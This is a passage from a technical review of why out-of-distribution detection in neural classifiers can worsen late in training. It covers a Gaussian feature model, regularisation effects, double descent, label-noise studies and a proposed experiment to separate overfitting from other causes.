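| 50,000 | 99.3% | 61.3% | 89.3% | 89.2% | 94.9% |

With a fixed threshold, the share of OOD inputs accepted rises from 4.6% to 89.2%, but the share of ID inputs accepted also rises because all the outputs get larger. AUROC changes much less. It peaks at about 66.7% with 8,000 shared features and then declines slowly, while FPR95 is still slightly better at 50,000 features than at 10,000.

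AUROC rises and later falls for different reasons. Without shared features, noise often gives ID outputs the wrong sign, and the detection score ignores the sign. A moderate number of shared features pushes most outputs clearly to one side of zero, so the score reflects the full advantage that ID inputs get from the special feature. That advantage stays at 1 on average, while the noise in $f$ keeps growing with $d$, so the ID and OOD scores eventually overlap more.

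This matches the shape of the AUROC curve in the width experiment and shows how accuracy can improve while detection gets worse. However, the decline is modest, and the model covers classifiers with different numbers of features rather than one classifier at different points in training.

### Weight decay, early stopping and dropout in this model

With unlimited training data, neither weight decay nor early stopping can change AUROC in this model. Let $\mu = (1, \eta, \dots, \eta)$ be the average features of class $+1$. If the classifier minimises squared error plus the penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$, also called an L2 penalty, its weights are

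$$w = \frac{\mu}{\sigma^2 + \lambda + \lVert\mu\rVert^2}$$

Changing $\lambda$ multiplies all the weights by the same factor. With 50,000 shared features, $\lVert\mu\rVert^2 = 6$, so raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 changes the special feature's weight from 1/7 to 1/8 and each shared weight from 0.01/7 to 0.01/8. This shrinks the outputs but doesn't change their order.

Gradient descent that starts from zero also keeps the weights proportional to $\mu$ at every step, so stopping it early gives another rescaled copy of the same classifier. AUROC would therefore stay constant throughout training, which leaves the late decline unexplained. AUROC would decline late only if the network learned the special feature before the shared ones. Deep networks may well do this, but the model does not include it.

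These results depend on unlimited data. With a limited training set, random errors affect some weights more than others, and both controls can reduce those errors unevenly. Real networks also learn their features. The model therefore doesn't contradict the improvement that moderate weight decay produced on WRN.

An L1 penalty, $\lambda\sum_j |w_j|$, works differently because it pulls on every nonzero weight with the same force, however small the weight is. It can therefore set weak weights to exactly zero. Cheng and colleagues give the solution as

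$$w_1 = \max(1-\lambda,\,0), \qquad w_i = \max(\eta-\lambda,\,0)$$

so the shared features disappear once $\lambda$ reaches $\eta = 0.01$. Their proof leaves out the correlations between features that the class means create. Including them lowers the cutoff to about 0.005, but the L1 penalty still removes the weak features first.

Removing all 50,000 shared features would raise AUROC only from 61.3% to 63.5% and lower accuracy from 99.3% to 84.1%. A weaker L1 penalty, with $\lambda$ at about 0.0027, reduces each shared weight from 0.01 to 0.002 times the special weight. This raises AUROC to 72.8% and lowers accuracy only to 96.6%. Measured relative to the special weight, the average advantage of ID inputs remains 1, but the standard deviation of the noise falls from 2.4 to 1.1.

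Cheng and colleagues use this result to motivate pruning, since removing small weights has a similar effect to an L1 penalty. The comparison is only approximate for a deep network, where a small weight may not belong to a shared feature.

Dropout makes detection worse in the same model. For squared error, masking the features at rate $p$ adds the penalty

$$\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j w_j^2\,E[x_j^2]$$

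where $E[x_j^2]$ is the average square of feature $j$. This average is 2 for the special feature and about 1 for each shared one, so dropout penalises the special feature more. At $p = 0.5$ with 50,000 shared features, each shared weight rises from 0.01 to 0.015 times the special weight. AUROC falls from 61.3% to 58.0%, and accuracy barely changes, at 99.2%. Spreading evidence over many features is harmful here because the many features are the ones that OOD inputs share.

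The two explanations could both be right. An image of a curled-up dog lacks the features that usually identify dogs, so a network may learn to classify it from weak cues such as the colour of the carpet. Atypical images would then be one reason networks learn shared features. Repeating the feature comparison on networks trained with and without atypical images would test this.

### Double descent

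A third theory concerns the number of parameters. In *double descent*, test error falls, rises and then falls again as a model gets larger. The peak usually occurs near the interpolation threshold, the smallest size at which the model can fit its training data exactly. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) explains the second fall with a linear model. Once there are more parameters than training examples, many parameter settings fit the data perfectly, and adding parameters spreads the signal so that each parameter matters less.

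Least squares shows how sharp the peak can be. With $n$ training examples and $p$ independent Gaussian features, the noise contributes to the expected test error in proportion to

$$1 + \frac{p}{n-p-1} \;\text{ if } p < n-1, \qquad 1 + \frac{n}{p-n-1} \;\text{ if } p > n+1$$

With 1,000 examples, this factor is 2 for 500 features, 111 for 990, 11 for 1,100 and 2 again for 2,000. When the number of features is close to the number of examples, fitting the noise in the training data requires very large weights.

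In *Double Descent Meets Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ben Ammar, Brellmann and colleagues (2024) extend this kind of analysis to OOD detection. They define OOD risk as the average squared difference between a classifier's outputs and those of an ideal classifier on ID inputs, plus the same average on OOD inputs. The ideal classifier is correct and confident on ID inputs and gives a probability of 0.5 on OOD inputs. For least-squares classifiers on Gaussian data, they show that classification error and OOD risk both peak at the interpolation threshold.

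Ben Ammar and colleagues found double descent in detection experiments with convolutional networks and vision transformers. However, the largest models were not always the best detectors, and models below the interpolation threshold sometimes did better. They propose a measure based on neural collapse to identify those cases.

OOD risk can rise while AUROC stays the same. This happens if all outputs become too large but the order of the inputs doesn't change, much as the share of OOD inputs above a fixed threshold rose in the Gaussian model. The experiments on real networks are therefore better evidence that double descent affects detection than the theorem is.

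Double descent is an unlikely explanation for the late decline. The theorem predicts that classification and detection get worse together near the threshold, but in both groups' experiments test error was still falling when detection began to decline. In the width experiment, too, accuracy rose steadily while AUROC fell.

The usual overfitting controls can also remove the peak. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that double descent is no longer expected with common practices such as early stopping. It is most likely to appear in a lightly regularised network that is only just large enough to fit its training data. Early stopping might improve both classification and detection there, whereas in the late decline, stopping early enough to protect detection means losing some accuracy.

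## Whether detection ability can be told apart from overfitting

Cheng and colleagues call the late decline in detection overfitting, but Zhu and colleagues disagree. Both groups saw detection get worse while errors on held-out ID images were still falling. They disagree partly about what "overfitting" means and partly about whether the process that makes a classifier overfit also makes it a worse detector. If it does, the usual controls and warning signs for overfitting should work for detection too.

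### Two meanings of overfitting

Cheng and colleagues point out that AUROC begins to fall as training error nears zero, when the network has little left to learn from most of its training images. They argue that further training makes it memorise the data. The AUROC curve also has the shape of a typical overfitting curve, in which performance on new data peaks and then declines while the training loss keeps falling.

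Zhu and colleagues use the narrower definition of overfitting, which requires error on held-out ID data to rise. They add that the network is trained to classify, so a loss of detection isn't a failure to generalise on its training task. They also distinguish memorising atypical images, which improves the classification of new ID images, from memorising in the usual sense, which harms it. They expect that harm to appear only if training continues for longer than it did in their runs.

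They write that their networks do not overfit because they trained them with dropout and weight decay. This argument is weak because networks trained with both can still overfit. The falling test loss is much better evidence.

Cheng and colleagues call the problem overfitting, but their Gaussian model does not show overfitting in the usual sense. Its classifier is the most accurate one possible for the ID data, and every weak feature helps to identify the class. Detection suffers there because classification and detection favour different features. Zhu and colleagues reject the word "overfitting" but blame the memorising of unusual training images, which is close to what many people mean by it.

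Overfitting could be defined more broadly as any loss of performance on new inputs during longer training, and stage B would then qualify. But calling it overfitting would no longer imply that the problem shows up in held-out accuracy or that dropout helps, so those claims would need separate evidence.

### Accuracy, confidence and detection

A classifier can also overfit in its confidence. Its loss on held-out data rises while its accuracy stays the same, because it becomes surer of its mistakes. Suppose a network classifies 95 of 100 held-out images correctly at both epoch 60 and epoch 100:

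| | Epoch 60 | Epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct class, 95 correctly classified images | 0.95 | 0.999 |
| Probability of the correct class, 5 misclassified images | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| Average loss | 0.16 | 0.35 |

The network is more confident about all 100 images, but the five mistakes more than double the average loss. If there are only two classes, dividing every logit by about 2.3 brings the loss at epoch 100 down to 0.20. This doesn't change the order of the maximum logits, so if this simple excess confidence were the only problem, detection with the maximum logit would not decline.

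Test loss was still falling in Zhu and colleagues' networks when detection declined, so on average the networks showed neither kind of overfitting. Validation loss did not rise in Colombo and colleagues' text classifiers either. Cheng and colleagues describe test error rather than test loss, so overfitting of confidence could have begun during their stage B.

The average loss can fall even while predictions on some ID images get worse, because larger gains on other images can outweigh the harm. An engineer who watches only the average will get no warning of this.

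### Are better classifiers better detectors?

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) found in *Open-Set Recognition* that more accurate classifiers were usually better at flagging unfamiliar classes. This appears to conflict with the late decline, in which detection falls as accuracy rises. Their task, open-set recognition, is to classify known classes and flag unknown ones. The unknown classes often come from the same dataset as the known ones, so the task resembles near-OOD detection.

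In one experiment, researchers trained a small convolutional network on six of CIFAR-10's ten classes and tested whether it could flag images from the other four as unfamiliar. Across several datasets split this way and three training methods, accuracy on the known classes and AUROC for detecting the unfamiliar ones had a correlation of 0.95. Part of this correlation comes from differences between datasets. Both tasks are easy on handwritten digits and much harder on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs. Pooling such datasets would give a high correlation even if accuracy and detection were unrelated within each one.

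Their ImageNet comparison avoids this problem because all the classifiers have the same 1,000 known classes. Across architectures, the correlation was 0.88 for unknown classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for less similar ones. Among the ResNets, the correlations were 0.99 and 1.00 respectively, but those networks differ in size as well as accuracy.

Vaze and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation based on calibration. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the predictions it makes with probability 0.8 are correct. With unlimited data, minimising the usual classification loss gives a perfectly calibrated classifier. They reason that a network with lower test error should be closer to this ideal, and so should give lower confidence to inputs unlike its training data. However, calibration concerns only ID inputs, so a classifier could be perfectly calibrated on photographs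 of dogs and still classify every photograph of an apple with probability 0.99.

They also observed that feature vectors for known classes grew much longer during training than those for unknown classes. Longer features tend to give larger logits, so this should help the maximum logit separate known from unknown classes. Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, saw the ID and OOD scores overlap more late in training. Both can happen if the scores also spread out. Suppose ID scores average 10 and OOD scores average 6, both following Gaussian distributions with a standard deviation of 2. AUROC is then 92%. If the averages later rise to 16 and 10 but the standard deviation doubles to 4, AUROC falls to 86%, even though the gap between the averages has grown from 4 to 6.

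### Comparing models and comparing stages

Zhu and colleagues reply that Vaze and colleagues compare different models, while the late decline in detection occurs between stages of a single model's training. Both findings can therefore be true. Suppose network A goes from 90% to 92% accuracy late in training while its AUROC falls from 88% to 86%, and network B goes from 94% to 96% while its AUROC falls from 92% to 90%. At the end of training, network B is both more accurate and better at detection, although both networks detected better earlier in training.

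Their evidence from comparing models is limited. They compare DenseNet-101 with WRN-40-4. The two models' accuracies differ by 0.15 points, less than the WRN's spread of 0.19 points between runs, so accuracy can hardly explain why DenseNet detects much better. Cheng and colleagues tested two networks whose accuracies differ more. On CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 classified 79.72% of images correctly and ResNet-18 classified 75.83%, but WideResNet had a lower energy AUROC (78.03% against 81.36%). The two networks' nearest-neighbour AUROCs were almost equal.

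Zhu and colleagues' training curves give more direct evidence than their table for the comparison within one model, because the table uses Unleashing Mask in place of an earlier checkpoint.

The reply also leaves out part of what Vaze and colleagues did. On TinyImageNet they trained the same small network with progressively better recipes, averaging over five choices of known and unknown classes and scoring with the maximum logit:

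| Training recipe | ID accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 100 epochs, learning rate reduced in steps | 64.3% | 69.6% |
| 200 epochs, cosine schedule | 77.7% | 74.8% |
| The same with stronger augmentation | 79.8% | 76.6% |
| 600 epochs, learning rate restarted twice | 82.5% | 78.2% |
| The same with warm-up and label smoothing | 84.2% | 83.0% |

Here, longer training improved both accuracy and detection while the architecture stayed fixed. The schedule also changed each time, so the improvement is not due to extra epochs alone. Vaze and colleagues chose the strength of augmentation and label smoothing by validation accuracy, and the chosen settings also worked well for detection. Xiong and colleagues found that label smoothing had the opposite effect on ImageNet-200, so the same technique does not always change accuracy and detection in the same direction.

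These results don't rule out a late decline in detection, because they compare the final networks of separate runs. Detection could have peaked before the end of each run and still finished better than under the previous recipe. Vaze and colleagues also plotted AUROC over a single run on CIFAR-10, but they used the plot to compare detection scores and did not discuss whether AUROC peaked before accuracy.

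When models are compared, the more accurate one is not always better at out-of-distribution detection. Krumpl and colleagues kept the architecture fixed and found that, as accuracy increased, detection first improved and then worsened. Raising DenseNet's weight decay to 0.001 improved accuracy but harmed detection. Separating comparisons between models from comparisons between stages of training therefore resolves the apparent contradiction, but it does not explain when detection worsens as accuracy improves.

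The accuracy range probably matters. Vaze and colleagues' TinyImageNet recipes span 20 percentage points of accuracy, while a network late in training may gain only one or two. Some other change could easily outweigh a weak general benefit from accuracy over such a small range. Vaze and colleagues note that their trend looked less clear at very high accuracy, though AUROC was also close to its maximum there.

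The kind of OOD data may matter even more. For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, Unleashing Mask mainly improved far-OOD detection. It did not improve detection of CIFAR-100 images, the OOD data most similar to the unfamiliar classes that Vaze and colleagues tested. The late decline may therefore be mostly in far-OOD detection, which they hardly tested.

*OOD Detection with immature Models* attributes the success of partly trained generative models to low-level features such as dominant colours and textures, which are more prominent early in training. If classifiers also rely less on such features as training continues, they could get worse at flagging textures while still improving on unfamiliar animals. This change in what the network represents could happen without conventional overfitting.

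### Wrong labels as a test

Label noise makes conventional overfitting much easier to produce. If a training photograph of a cat has the label "truck", memorising that label can only make the network worse at recognising other cats. Large networks tend to memorise wrong labels late in training, so stopping early usually improves accuracy. If conventional overfitting harms detection, stopping early should also improve detection.

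Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, trained three small architectures (a convolutional network, a transformer and a network built from fully connected layers) on 22 sets of labels. Four sets were clean, six contained real labelling errors, and 12 contained artificial errors at matching rates. Using three random seeds and two checkpoints per run, they obtained 396 classifiers and tested them with 20 detectors on seven OOD sets. The ID test labels were always clean.

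The median AUROC fell by more than five points when only 9% of CIFAR-10's labels were wrong. The next table compares clean labels with two sets in which 40% were wrong, one with errors made by human annotators and the other with errors spread at random.

| Detection score | Clean labels | Human errors | Random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 91.3% | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Energy | 91.3% | 83.0% | 77.4% |
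| Nearest neighbour | 93.6% | 86.3% | 84.1% |
| GRAM | 94.5% | 88.6% | 88.0% |

Each AUROC comes from the best combination of architecture, seed and checkpoint, so a typical network would do worse. The feature-based scores held up better than the logit-based ones. But GRAM's result depended heavily on the architecture and was sometimes worse than chance on the two non-convolutional networks.

The drop in detection performance from clean to noisy labels reflects more than memorising. If 40% of labels are wrong at random over ten classes, the loss is lowest when the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.6 and each other class about 0.044. The correct class's logit is then only $\ln(0.6/0.044) \approx 2.6$ higher than each of the others. A network that learned these probabilities perfectly and memorised nothing would still be much less confident about ID images than one trained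 on clean labels.

Comparing early and late checkpoints of the same run removes that difference. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues saved both the last checkpoint and an earlier one with the best accuracy on clean validation labels. Almost all of the 20 detectors identified out-of-distribution inputs better with the early checkpoint. However, they counted any statistical test value below 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, as favouring the early checkpoint, which is lenient because only values near zero are strong evidence.

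This is still the best sign that conventional overfitting can harm detection and that one stopping rule can limit both. The late decline on clean labels may have a different cause. On clean CIFAR-10, accuracy kept rising after detection peaked, and stopping by accuracy barely helped DenseNet. Using this rule with noisy training data also requires some clean validation labels.

In the same study, human and random labelling errors at the same rate led to similar classification accuracy, but random errors usually harmed detection more. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also chose a temperature that made the softmax probabilities fit held-out ID labels, and detection got worse than with the ordinary softmax score. Correcting confidence on ID data can therefore fail to improve detection, at least for networks trained on noisy labels.

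### Correct and incorrect ID inputs

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also measured AUROC separately for ID images that the network classified correctly and those it misclassified. If $a$ is the accuracy, overall AUROC is the weighted average of the two:

$$\text{AUROC} = a\,A_{\text{correct}} + (1-a)\,A_{\text{incorrect}}$$

For the softmax score, the median $A_{\text{incorrect}}$ was about 50%. The score could not separate misclassified ID images from OOD images, regardless of the classifier's accuracy. Only four detectors had a median of at least 60%: GRAM, two versions of Mahalanobis distance, and ViM. All four use the network's features, and ViM combines them with logits.

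As with the ImageNet networks discussed earlier, better classification can therefore raise AUROC even if $A_{\text{correct}}$ and $A_{\text{incorrect}}$ stay fixed. This explains some of the correlation that Vaze and colleagues found, but probably not all of it. Their first TinyImageNet recipe reached 64.3% accuracy and 69.6% AUROC. If $A_{\text{incorrect}}$ was 50%, $A_{\text{correct}}$ must have been about 80%. With both values fixed, raising accuracy to 84.2% would raise AUROC by about six points, to about 76%. AUROC actually rose by more than 13 points, so the better recipes probably also improved the scores.

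By the same formula, most of the late decline in Zhu and colleagues' DenseNet probably comes from ID images that the network classifies correctly, so better classification would not fix it. The finished network had an AUROC 1.7 points lower than after Unleashing Mask, even though it classified more images correctly. It misclassified only 6% of its ID test images, so for $A_{\text{incorrect}}$ alone to explain the difference, it would have to be almost 30 points lower in the finished network, and lower still once the gain from higher accuracy is included.

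### An experiment that would separate the effects

A decisive experiment would extend the test of the three controls proposed earlier by measuring classification, confidence and detection throughout each training run. Researchers would train DenseNet-101 and WRN-40-4 with weight decay alone, with dropout alone and with neither, using several strengths of each and several random seeds.

A second group of runs would use the same settings with 20% of the training labels replaced at random. Held-out accuracy should fall late in at least some of these runs, which would show how conventional overfitting affects each detection score. A few runs should also keep the learning rate constant.

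At every epoch, the researcher would record:

- training loss and error
- accuracy and loss on held-out ID images, with the loss also measured after fitting one temperature on separate ID images
- AUROC and FPR95 for near-OOD and far-OOD data, using softmax probability, maximum logit, energy, nearest-neighbour distance and Mahalanobis distance
- AUROC for correctly and incorrectly classified ID images separately

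Evaluating every OOD image at every epoch would take a lot of compute, so researchers can use a sample instead. With 2,000 ID and 2,000 OOD images, an AUROC near 90% has a standard error of about half a point, which is precise enough to track a decline of several points when results are averaged over seeds.

The researcher can apply any early-stopping rule to the saved results. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026), a study of how much results vary between training runs, notes that different seeds may converge at different rates. The researcher should therefore choose the stopping epoch separately for each seed, using ID images not used in the final evaluation. Choosing the epoch with the best average accuracy over all seeds would test a rule that cannot be applied to a single run.

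Comparing only the final networks could lead to the wrong conclusion about a control such as dropout. Suppose a network without dropout reaches 92% accuracy at epoch 50 with an AUROC of 93%, then finishes at 94% accuracy with an AUROC of 91%. With dropout, it reaches 92% accuracy at epoch 70, also with an AUROC of 93%, and finishes at 93% accuracy with an AUROC of 92%. Dropout raises the final AUROC by one point but makes no difference at equal accuracy. It may only have slowed training, and stopping early could have the same effect with less computation. If the dropout network's AUROC had been 95% at 92% accuracy, dropout would have improved detection in some other way.

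Two checkpoints with equal accuracy may come from stages with different learning rates, so the runs with a constant learning rate matter here too. Accuracy also fluctuates between epochs, so averaging over a few neighbouring checkpoints would give a fairer match.

The possible explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Held-out ID data | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional overfitting | Error starts to rise | Declines at about the same time, and controls that delay one delay the other |
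| Overfitting of confidence | Loss rises but accuracy does not fall, and fitting a temperature removes most of the rise | Softmax score declines, but maximum logit and feature-based scores hold up |
| A separate effect | Error and loss still fall | Declines anyway, and controls change it even at equal accuracy |

Comparing the detection scores would also help locate the damage. If detection worsens with the logit-based scores but not with the feature-based ones, the problem is probably in the last layer or the size of the logits. Retraining the last layer of a late checkpoint would test this. If detection also worsens with the nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis scores, the features have probably changed. That change may be reversible, since UMAP improved detection in several trained networks by switching off some of their weights.

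More than one explanation could be right. In the runs with wrong labels, detection might start to decline while accuracy is still rising, then decline faster once the network memorises those labels. Stopping at the best accuracy would then prevent only the later, faster decline. A control such as dropout could also help with only one part of the decline, for example by delaying the memorising of wrong labels without changing the earlier decline.
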